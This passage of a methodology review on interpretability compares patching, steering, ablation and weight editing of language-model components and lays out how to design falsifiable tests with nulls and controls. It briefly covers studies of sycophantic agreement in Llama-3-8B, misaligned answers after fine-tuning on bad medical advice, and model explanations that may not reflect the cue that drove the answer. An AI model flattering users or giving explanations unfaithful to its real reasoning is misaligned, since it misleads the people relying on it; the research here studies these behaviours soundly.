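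High faithfulness does not show that a set of heads belongs to the circuit either, because the set can be enough to produce most of a behaviour even when removing it has little effect. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, keeping one set of attention heads in a Llama model and zeroing all the others preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy. Zeroing only that set reduced accuracy by just 5.6%.

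## Do findings survive a move from patching to steering or editing weights?

Patching findings often fail to hold under steering or weight editing, but those experiments usually test a stronger or different claim. A patch inserts a value that the network computed itself, whereas steering and weight editing usually introduce something the network did not compute. A component can therefore pass a patching test and fail a steering test without either result being wrong.

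### Does steering recreate the state that a patch would insert?

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared patching and steering at the same place in the same models. They steered with function vectors, which represent a task. To build one for English-to-Spanish translation, they gave the model prompts with ten translated examples, found the attention heads whose outputs best conveyed the task, and averaged those outputs. Adding the vector while the model read prompts with scrambled examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for "cat", made the correct translation more likely.

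One explanation is that the vector puts the model into the state it would have reached with correct examples. If so, patching in that state should also work, and so should a steering vector no larger than the natural difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on translation in a Llama model and on changing present-tense verbs to past tense in a Qwen model, using 64 new prompts for each task. Every intervention acted only at the last token of the scrambled prompt. The table gives the average gain in the correct answer's log-probability over an alternative, as a share of the gain from the first intervention.

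| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer | 1 | 1 |
| Patch from the correct prompt at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | **0.544** | **0.824** |
| Add the function vector at the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add a comparison vector as long as the full-strength one | 0.612 to 0.665 (random: 0.175) | −0.316 to 0.085 |

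The first intervention replaces the last token's final activation, from which the model computes its answer, so the output must match that of the correct prompt. This closes the whole gap between the prompts, and the other figures are therefore the fractions of that gap that the other interventions recover.

Both predictions failed. The full-strength vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The patch at one layer had almost no effect.

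Neither failure shows that the model lacks a task state. The one-layer patch leaves the scrambled examples in the earlier tokens, where later layers can still read them. The model may also build the task state at a later layer than the one patched. The natural-size vector's effect may be proportional to its length. Dividing Qwen's full-strength effect by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the measured value, but the same calculation for Llama gives 0.032, about twice the measured value.

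Shih and colleagues conclude only that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation at that layer. They tested a stronger claim than the original finding, which was that the vector changes the answer.

The comparison vectors test whether the effect depends on the vector's direction. It did in Llama, but in Qwen the function vector for another task worked slightly better than the one for the task being tested. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore weak evidence of what the vector represents.

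One edit in the same study did behave like a change of state. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit at one token but left the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits in random subspaces of the same rank produced this result in about 2% of cases. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match.

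On the first version of this task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out examples, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the successful edit used. Two interventions can therefore have similar effects on the output while changing mostly different parts of the activation.

Shih and colleagues separate three conclusions an experimenter might draw from steering. A changed answer shows that the vector can control behaviour. If other vectors of the same length don't change the answer, the effect is also specific to the direction. To show that the vector has written a state, the experimenter must find a later computation that uses the edited value as it would use a real one.

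### Directions that can be read but not controlled

Researchers often find a steering direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a variable from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable. Steering along the probe's direction tests the stronger claim that changing this information changes the output.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint, ran this test on six Pythia models at eight points in training. From training step 1,000 onward, the probes scored at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xun added a vector of length 1 along each probe's direction and compared its effect with those of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. Steering made the answers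 worse in four early cases and improved them in one. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so the single improvement is not good evidence of control.

Besides a real gap between reading and control, the failure could be due to a steering vector that was too short. Natural activations along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times over training and model size, while the main edit kept a length of 1. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat across a range of strengths, which counts against this explanation within that range. However, the function vectors that worked in Qwen and Llama were far longer than the natural differences.

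The other possibility is that the early models had not yet learned to use the variable. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answers distinguished the two classes barely better than chance, with a score of 0.524. A variable that a probe can decode from such a model probably reflects surface features of the prompt. But the score rose to 0.909 by the end of training, and steering still had no clear effect. The result is therefore evidence against using a probe's direction for control without testing it, though it does not rule out that another direction would work.

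*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), another single-author study, found a different kind of gap in Llama-3-8B. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of what the user says. Buchan wrote opposing opinions on 25 topics, presented each opinion in a separate conversation, and counted agreement with both sides as sycophancy. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement.

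The steering vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The model's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement. Their main directions of variation had a similarity score of 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same data. The steering vector nevertheless projected equally onto both.

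This experiment does not test whether steering can control the distinction. Buchan built the vector to separate agreement from disagreement, so there was no reason to expect it to separate one kind of agreement from the other. A direct test would steer along a direction that distinguishes the two kinds. Buchan leaves open whether better-chosen directions would succeed.

The vector did affect sycophantic agreement much more, and Buchan argues that this was not because sycophantic agreement started higher, since the model initially agreed with 93% of the sycophantic items and 96% of the true statements. But agreement rates this close to 100% can hide large differences in confidence. The model may have been only slightly inclined to agree that cats are better than dogs, and strongly inclined to agree that the Earth is round. The same vector would then reverse many more of the sycophantic answers.

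Some readable directions do control the output. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese activations in Qwen 3.5-2B switched the model's output from either language to the other, while random vectors of the same length did not. A probe result therefore doesn't predict whether steering will work, and the experimenter has to try it.

Patching and erasing a direction can also give different results. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied Mamba-130M, a small language model that processes text in sequence without attention. Patching the clean activation at one position in layer 22 almost fully restored the correct answer, even though the model's record of the earlier text was still corrupted. Removing the probe's direction from that layer did little damage, and so did removing up to 32 of the directions along which activations vary most.

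Neither cut erased the information, which remained available in other directions, so the paper rejects the conclusion that layer 22 is sufficient but not necessary. The patch tested the whole activation, while each cut tested whether the model depends on a few particular directions within it.

### Repairing one prompt and changing another

A more demanding patching test moves a component's activation into a prompt that calls for a different computation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compared this test with three weaker ones on attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke tested each selected head or group of heads in up to four ways:

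1. **Necessity.** Does zeroing the head damage this type of task more than others?
2. **Decodability.** Can a probe read the type of task from the head's output?
3. **Repair.** After ablation, does restoring the head's clean output in the same prompt undo the damage?
4. **Transfer.** Does moving the head's output into another prompt make the model perform the source prompt's computation?

The table shows five of the heads. All five passed the first two tests. Repair is the share of the damage undone by restoring the head's output over the prompt's tokens, and transfer is the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

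| Model and task | Head | Repair | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 23.12 | 0.02 | Not applicable |

Head 23.12 failed the repair test because its output mattered while the model was producing the answer, not while it was reading the prompt. None of the eight heads or head groups that passed the repair test passed the transfer test.

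The first row shows why the controls matter. Moving head 0.0's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition answer more likely, but an output from another prompt with the same computation as the target raised the score even more. The patch had therefore moved general information about the source prompt rather than the addition operation.

Repair is much weaker evidence than transfer. Restoring a head's clean output at every position reverses the ablation, so it is guaranteed to work. The repair test can therefore show only at which positions the output was needed. Transfer tests the stronger claim that the head's output carries the computation into a new context.

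A failed transfer also doesn't rule out that the head helps select the computation. The rest of the network is still processing a subtraction prompt. If switching to addition requires input from several heads, transferring only one will do nothing, just as restoring one input to an AND gate does nothing while another is off.

Quirke ran two kinds of positive control to check whether the transfer method could detect a real effect. In Qwen, adding a known function vector to a prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly called for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. This control shows that the method can supply a missing task, but not that it can override an existing one.

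The other control used a small transformer trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact internal state for the operation. Changing that state raised the rate at which the model switched operations from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random vector. Quirke treats the other two runs as inconclusive because they did not form a strong state. The successful control changed the residual stream rather than an attention head, so the method's sensitivity to heads remains unproven.

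Quirke then tried steering on longer calculations, such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, in Qwen. A probe could easily distinguish addition from subtraction, but steering along the difference between them never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials in each direction. The 95% upper limit for each direction was 10.9%, well below the 30% effect that Quirke had set as a reference. In one direction, though, the vector barely affected the output, so that result is weaker evidence. A similar result on $(a \pm b) + c$ makes a large effect of this particular vector unlikely.

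Quirke declared the corresponding Llama test invalid because the experimental code failed before the intervention, so that test is not evidence for or against the finding. The full transfer test also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task type. Even so, the results are good evidence that passing the first three tests does not guarantee passing the fourth.

### Different steering vectors can use the same circuit

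Agreement is easier to find when the interventions test the same claim. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built three steering vectors for one behaviour. One was the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, and they trained the other two with different objectives. They applied all three at the same layer in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and used a gradient-based approximation of patching to find the connections that carried each vector's effect.

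The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, where 1 means the same direction. But the circuits found for any two vectors shared roughly 90% or more of the connections in the smaller circuit. A circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice the size carried less than 10%.

All three methods supported the same claim about which connections carry the steering effect. But they share any weakness that comes from adding a vector at that layer, so Cheng and colleagues' result is evidence about how steering works, and not necessarily about how the unsteered model produces the same behaviour.

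### Does finding a component show where to edit?

Khemais's equivalence proof shows that moving from activations to weights does not by itself change the result. A later paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), states the equivalence for every value in the network, not only the output. Results differ when the weight edit does something the activation intervention does not, such as writing new information.

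The best-known example concerns factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing, their noise-based patching method, to choose which MLP layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing predicts which edits succeed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and then used ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, to replace each fact with a false one, editing a single layer each time.

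The tracing effect barely predicted edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that almost every edit worked. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the others, which left little to predict from tracing results. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and measures of success, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

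The edit also tested a different claim from tracing, which identifies the activations that can restore the true answer after noise has removed it. ROME shows where new weights can produce a false answer, and those weights may override a fact even if they are far from where the model stores it.

Hase and colleagues tried to make editing more like tracing. In one variant, they edited the weights so that the model gave the true answer despite the noise, which gave the edit the same input and goal as tracing. Tracing effects were then related to edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stores the fact, especially when edits succeed at almost any layer.

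Patching can sometimes improve decisions about which weights to keep. Deleting a component's weights has the same effect as setting its output to zero. Guo and colleagues used this equivalence to test their comparison of swapping and zeroing, which Khemais cites as an observed example of patching and ablation giving different results. They kept the two components of GPT-2 small that their method ranked highest for factual recall and zeroed the other 22. The model retained 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when they chose the two components by zero ablation alone.

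The final test also zeroed components, but it removed nearly everything except two of them, whereas ordinary zero ablation removes one component from an otherwise intact network. It therefore tested a stronger claim, that the two components are enough to support much of the behaviour. The ranking also applies only to factual recall. On IOI, zeroing the first MLP did more damage than swapping its output, the reverse of the factual recall result.

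*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) moved from weights to activations. It selected neurons in medical language models by changing their weights and measuring the effect on the model's preference between answers, then tested those neurons by replacing their activations with averages. Accuracy on a medical exam fell by 12 to 14 percentage points in four models, by 6.2 in another and by 28.4 in a sixth.

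The second intervention tested the broader claim that the neurons matter for accuracy. The drops in accuracy support this claim, but the study did not mean-ablate a random set of neurons for comparison, so some of the damage may come from ablating neurons in general rather than these in particular.

### Swapping weights and swapping the cache

*Weight Patching* compared general (base) and specialised (instruction-tuned) versions of Llama on tasks with simple formatting rules, such as writing entirely in capital letters. For each attention head or MLP neuron, the experimenters copied either its weights or its activation from the tuned model into the base model, then measured how closely an internal activation matched the direction associated with following the instruction.

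Activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in the early layers. The researchers argue that the early neurons create the instruction signal and the heads pass it on. On the capital-letters task, ablating the heads found by activation patching damaged performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

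Weight patching and activation patching can disagree. Suppose fine-tuning changes a head's input but not its weights. Copying the head's weights from one model to the other then does nothing, while copying its activation may have a large effect. Weight patching tests whether the head's changed weights introduce the behaviour, whereas activation patching tests whether its output carries the behaviour, and neither claim implies the other.

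Some evidence suggests a connection between the heads found by activation patching and the neurons found by weight patching. The researchers traced the inputs of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and compared the resulting neurons with those found by weight patching. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 0.353 across six tasks, and it was similar in the two larger models. However, the tracing method multiplies each weight's change by a gradient, as does the approximation used to screen neurons for weight patching, so some of the overlap may come from this shared calculation.

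In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) divided the model differently, separating prompt processing from answer generation to test which stage gives rise to a fine-tuned behaviour. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then exchanged key-value caches between the base and tuned versions, so that each version generated answers from the other's stored representation of the prompt.

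The table shows the four possible results. "Tuned cache" means the base model generates from the tuned model's cache, and "tuned weights" means the tuned model generates from the base model's cache.

| Behaviour with tuned cache | Behaviour with tuned weights | What produces it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The cache | Replying in German, replying in lowercase |
| No | Yes | The weights during generation | Extracting data, converting spelling to pronunciation |
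| Yes | Yes | Either one | Writing out reasoning in Llama |
| No | No | Both together | Harmful answers in Qwen, without the last prompt token's cache |

The last two rows correspond to the OR and AND gates, for which denoising and noising give different results. Swapping the cache in only one direction would miss the difference, because one direction tests whether the tuned cache is enough to produce the behaviour and the other tests whether the tuned model relies on it.

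Most behaviours fell into the first two groups. Styles of response and general tendencies usually depended on the cache, while new abilities depended mainly on the weights used during generation. Some effects were only partial, which this grouping doesn't show. After training on bad medical advice, the tuned Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so without the tuned model's cache, but did so 4.8% of the time when it used that cache throughout the prompt and answer.

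Much of the effect came from a few tokens, including the last token of the prompt and the fixed text that marks the start of the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example, so Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to store the behaviour there. Where the behaviour is stored also depends on how the model was trained. With higher learning rates, or when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of a small added set, the tuned weights were better at producing the response styles without the tuned cache.

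## How is a test across interventions designed so that a claim can fail it?

When a patching result fails to carry over to steering or weight editing, a researcher can reply that the new intervention tests something else. This is often correct, but if researchers can always give this reply, no result can count against a claim. They can avoid this problem by working out what the claim implies under each intervention before running the test. This takes six steps, illustrated here with head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit.

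### Step 1: State the claim and its scope

A testable claim specifies a component, its role, the model and the inputs. An example is the claim that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the name it attends to into the output on IOI sentences.

Each intervention also needs its own estimand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a statistical method for these experiments, defines it as the average of a bounded score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions:

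$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; I \sim P}\,[\,s(x, I)\,]$$

For a resample ablation of head 9.9, $D$ might be all IOI sentences that fit a list of templates, $P$ a random choice of the sentence that supplies the replacement value, and $s$ a measure of how much the output changes.

Some researchers would make the intervention part of the claim. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests explanations of a model of the fly's visual system, concludes that a claim should state the intervention for which it holds. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, likewise treats "necessary under zero ablation" and "necessary under resample ablation" as different claims. Naming the intervention is good practice for reporting a result, but no resample ablation can refute a claim that is only about zero ablation. The researcher therefore also needs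 a broader claim about what the head does, which the cross-mechanism test can refute.

### Step 2: Derive a prediction for each intervention

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. They advise researchers to state which operation they think the component performs and look for predictions that distinguish that operation from the alternatives.

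Suppose the input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Head 9.9 might be suppressing the repeated name, John, rather than copying. The table gives the predicted change in each name's logit under each account.

| Intervention on head 9.9 | If it copies the name it attends to | If it suppresses the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Insert its output from the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary" | "Anna" rises and "Mary" falls | Little change, because both sentences repeat "John" |
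| Mean-ablate it over sentences with three unrelated names | "Mary" falls | "John" rises |

Mean ablation lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" under either account, so it distinguishes the accounts only if the researcher scores each name separately. The patch distinguishes them more clearly.

A prediction also needs a minimum effect size, because with enough prompts even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. A minimum chosen for one intervention can't be assumed to suit another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising head 9.9 had almost nine times the effect of noising it. A researcher who required noising to have at least a quarter of the denoising effect would have rejected the best-known head in the circuit.

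Self-repair can also shrink an ablation's effect. Since the claim is about what head 9.9 itself contributes, the researcher can hold later components at their original values and require the head's direct effect to be at least, say, 0.5 logits.

### Step 3: Choose a second intervention with different weaknesses

If two interventions can produce the same artefact, their agreement does not rule it out. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* therefore does not count zero ablation and mean ablation as independent of each other, nor activation patching and path patching. It does count activation patching as independent of a method that reads the network's weights. The reason, according to Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence*, is that all interventions on a single component depend on the assumption that they can cleanly isolate its contribution.

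For head 9.9, the weight-based check is to multiply each name's vector by the head's value and output matrices and see whether the result favours the same name. This check involves no intervention, so it can complement a cross-mechanism test but not replace one.

The framework's rule works better when results from different interventions agree than when they disagree. Zero and mean ablation are similar, yet switching between them reversed the result for head 3 in Gemma-2-2B. A similar intervention can therefore expose a problem with a claim, although a matching result supports the claim less than one from a dissimilar intervention would.

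### Step 4: Fix the component before seeing outcomes

A researcher who tests every head and reports the best one has many chances to find support for a claim by luck. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) measured this problem in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture but different random seeds. It tested claims that some small set of attention heads reaches a given score, which was set half a percentage point above what the best set truly achieves, so the claims were false. Scoring every candidate set on the same prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

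Testing the chosen component on new prompts removes this advantage, as in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026). This single-author preprint tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The model then explained its answer, and Eftekharizadeh edited an activation left over from the question to see whether the start of the explanation changed.

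In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction that represents the cue had a small positive effect on the 298 questions reserved for checking the design, and the interval excluded zero. The estimate on the 1,616 test questions was slightly negative, and its interval included zero.

Eftekharizadeh's rule is stricter than using new prompts. The experimenter must never choose the site by the outcome of an intervention, because a control applied only to the site a search has selected comes too late. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where a linear model could best recover which option the cue named. This guards against choosing a site where any disturbance changes the output, which new prompts would not reveal because the site would behave the same way on them.

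Eftekharizadeh acknowledges a drawback of the rule. The best-scoring layer was layer 3 in one model and layer 2 in another. Both are close to the cue's own tokens, where the information is easy to read but the explanation may not use it. A failed test there provides little evidence about later layers.

A cross-mechanism test usually starts from a patching result, so the component was already chosen based on an outcome. A practical design is to keep that component, run both interventions on new prompts, and use a matched null to identify sites that respond to any intervention.

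### Step 5: Add a matched null and a positive control

A size-matched null, as in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, estimates the effect that any change of the same size at the same place would produce. For a patch, the null can also be a different source prompt or a different set of heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires its patches to do better than both patches from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens and patches to an equal number of random heads outside the circuit.

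Eftekharizadeh's results show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of null. Patching whole components from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the measured output by 0.194 when the source prompt contained the original cue, and by 0.189 when it contained a cue for a different option. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting an activation from another run, regardless of which option the cue named.

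The choice between two nulls mattered as much in Llama-3.2-3B. Erasing the cue direction in that model had the largest effect in the study, though it was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. It clearly exceeded the effect of random directions drawn to match the spread of natural activations. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted a direction by the same procedure, that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the random directions for comparison, the result would have looked specific to the cue. The scrambled-label null is stricter than the random one, but it is not a perfect match because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares.

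A positive control checks whether the test could have detected an effect if there were one. It should use the same operation on the same kind of component, and its known effect should be close to the minimum the claim predicts, because detecting a large effect doesn't show that the test can detect a small one. Eftekharizadeh first tried the component-ranking procedure on how the model chose its answer, using a different cue. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect. But the same procedure failed its sensitivity check on the explanation, where the signal was much weaker.

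The researcher could plant an effect in head 9.9 by adding to its output a vector that raises the logit of "Anna" by 0.5, then check that the analysis finds it. This would test the measurement, but showing that mean ablation removes the information it is supposed to remove would require a second control on a head with a known role.

### Step 6: Set the failure criterion in advance

*Construct Validity* requires three things before data collection: a metric $m$, a threshold $\tau$ and a dataset $D$. The claim about circuit $C$ fails if

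$$m(C, D) < \tau$$

A criterion for head 9.9 might require the patch to raise the logit for "Anna", and the ablation to lower the logit for "Mary", each by at least 0.5 more than its matched null does on 500 new sentences. The claim fails if either effect is smaller. The researcher should also decide in advance what to conclude if an interval includes the threshold, and declare the test void if the positive control fails.

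In May 2026 the framework's developers knew of no published circuit paper with a numerical failure condition set in advance. A few months later, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reported one for a related kind of claim. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the token that most disproportionately followed its activation. They ablated each feature and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that token than at predicting others. They compared these features with matched controls that were equally active but had different labels, and committed to withdrawing the claim if the interval for the difference between the two groups included zero.

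In the first run, ablation supported 46% of the selected features and 7% of the controls. After seeing this result, the researchers revised the pipeline, and the final figures were 45% and 0.5%. They list every change, and the difference has the same direction in both versions, but the advance commitment protects only the first run. Even that run departed from the written plan in how it decided whether ablation supported a feature. The criterion for passing the test was also easy to meet, because any clearly positive difference between selected features and controls would have been enough, however few features ablation supported.

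### Four published standards

Four published standards come close to this design but emphasise different parts of it. Eftekharizadeh's concentrates on nulls. It uses two operations, both of which act along a single unit direction $v$. If $h$ is the activation with the original cue and $h'$ is the activation with a cue for a different option, they are

$$\text{erase: } h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v \qquad\quad \text{interchange: } h \leftarrow h + \langle h' - h, v\rangle\, v$$

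The effect is 1 if the edit moves the model's next-token probabilities as far as changing the cue would. Let $\theta$ be the effect of the cue direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of a null direction. The claim passes only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The 95% interval for $\theta$ excludes zero.
- The upper 95% bound on $|\theta_0|/|\theta|$ is below 0.5.
- The 95% interval for $\theta_0$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

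None of these sets a minimum for $\theta$. Llama-3.2-1B passed under interchange with an effect of 0.00047, about 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh does not treat this as clean evidence, but because of the size of the edits rather than the small effect. The edit along the cue direction was roughly three times as large as the edit along one null direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the other.

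The standard also lets a claim pass under either erasing or interchange alone, on the grounds that the two operations test different things. Requiring both would have changed the outcome, because none of the four models showed a clear effect under both. In Llama-3.2-3B only erasing had a clear effect, and in Llama-3.2-1B only interchange did. Even a claim that passed under both would be subject to the weaknesses of editing a single direction, which the two operations share.

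Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, does require different interventions to succeed. The proposal is for models that work in several languages, and it has three parts:

- **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit must lower the behaviour's score by at least a set amount.
- **Sufficiency.** Patching the circuit from an input with a different meaning must move the score in the predicted direction by at least a set amount, without distorting the activation too far.
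- **Invariance.** Patching from an input with the same meaning in another language must change almost nothing, and so must patching a circuit that detects the language.

Long combines these into one score, the proportion of sampled interventions that give the predicted result, and accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold in every language. The combined score can hide a failure. If the sample contains equal numbers of ablations, meaning swaps, same-meaning patches and language-circuit patches, a circuit that never passes the necessity test can still score 0.75. A circuit that does nothing can score 0.5, because two of the four tests require almost no change.

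Setting a separate threshold for each kind of intervention would deal with the first problem. Long would guard against the second by choosing a threshold that few placebo circuits, such as random ones, reach. Long reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many published circuits would pass.

A claim can fail the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline in Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The first stage tests a pre-registered prediction on models that were not used to form it. The second intervenes on the network, for instance by editing weights or clamping activations, and measures the effect at several strengths. The third tests whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning.

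Bugaud applied the pipeline to a claim about small recurrent networks. The pre-registered test rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. The surviving prediction distinguished the two classes of network with a score of 0.97 on 300 new models, where 0.5 is chance. Testing hundreds of models suits claims about a whole population of small networks, but few researchers could train 300 large language models to test a claim about one attention head.

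Mechanistic Validity includes the most direct measure of disagreement between interventions. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism* defines a misalignment score as the variance of a component's rank across zero, mean, resample and noise ablation:

$$\text{Misalign}(c) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{methods}}[\mathrm{rank}(c)]$$

A head that ranks 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 2nd under the four methods scores 0.5, while one that ranks 3rd, 60th, 50th and 7th scores about 640. The score does not show which method is right. It can also be high for heads that hardly matter, since tiny changes in effect reorder the many heads with effects near zero.

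Under the framework, a low score counts as a robust, method-independent conclusion. This conflicts with the framework's rule that zero and mean ablation are not independent methods. Generic disruption could also produce a low score.

| Standard | Different interventions | Null or control | When a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eftekharizadeh | Erase and interchange, but either can pass alone | Scrambled-label and random directions | The effect is unclear or a null reproduces too much of it |
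| Long | Ablation and patching, both required | Same-meaning patches and placebo circuits | Too few interventions have the predicted result |
| Bugaud | Weight edits and clamping | Controls for confounds, several strengths | A result misses its pre-registered threshold |
| Mechanistic Validity's misalignment score | Four kinds of ablation | None in the score itself | The score has no fixed threshold |

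### What does each outcome rule out?

When the claim predicts an effect under both interventions, each intervention succeeds if its effect has the predicted sign, reaches the minimum size and exceeds the matched null by the required margin.

| Outcome | What it rules out | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | An artefact that only one of the interventions can produce | Artefacts that both can produce, and other accounts with the same predictions |
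| Only the original succeeds | The claim as stated | A narrower claim about what the original intervention measures, or an artefact of that intervention |
| Only the second succeeds | The claim as stated | A different claim, which needs its own test on new data |
| Neither succeeds | Effects of the predicted size for this component on these inputs | Smaller effects, other components and other inputs |
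| A positive control fails | Nothing about the claim | The claim and its alternatives, until the researcher repairs the test |

A component's role can still be unclear after a claim about it succeeds under both interventions. *Causal Evidence* notes that interventions cannot distinguish a component that computes a signal from one that only passes it on. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* uses the label "underdetermined" when the evidence fits several accounts about equally well. Its example is a circuit that completes Python function documentation, where the patching results fit both a circuit that tracks variable names and one that copies from a fixed distance back in the text.

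Hu and colleagues describe two interventions on the same brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the birds' song at once, but permanently damaging it impairs their song only for a while. This result counts against the claim that the region is indispensable for singing. It leaves open the narrower explanation that sudden silencing disrupts song by upsetting other circuits that normally receive the region's signals.

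*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives figures for four of the outcomes. Besides ablating each feature, the researchers activated it where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the feature's token. They got usable results for 405 features.

| Outcome | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both support the label | 162 | 40% |
| Only ablation | 21 | 5% |
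| Only activation | 100 | 25% |
| Neither | 122 | 30% |

A researcher using only ablation would have rejected the 100 features that activation supports. Some of these may promote their token without being needed for it. Others may be false positives, because the researchers ran no matched controls for activation and had not planned it as a test of the claim.

Eftekharizadeh takes a failed test to mean only that a claim is "not established", while *Verdicts* allows "disconfirmed" when a specific prediction fails. The difference comes largely from the kind of claim being tested. Eftekharizadeh asked whether an explanation uses the cue anywhere in the network, and testing one site cannot rule that out. The claim about head 9.9 names the site, the role and the expected effect, so failure in a well-controlled test can refute it.

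### Can a failed test always be blamed on the second intervention?

The main objection to this design is that any failure could mean either that the claim is false or that the intervention is flawed. If patching supports a claim and ablation does not, a defender can say that the ablation pushed the network into an unnatural state, or that self-repair hid the effect. Every intervention has some weakness, so a defender could always find such an explanation, and no claim would ever fail.

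Physics has a version of the same problem, which the sociologist of science Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Only good instruments can produce facts, but scientists recognise a good instrument by the facts it produces. Collins concluded that no formal criterion independent of the result can show that an apparatus works (summarised in Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras, 2002).

Ian Hacking replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, that different instruments have different errors. If two unrelated kinds of apparatus show the same pattern of dots, the pattern could be an artefact only by an absurd coincidence. This explains why agreement is persuasive, but not what to conclude when the instruments disagree.

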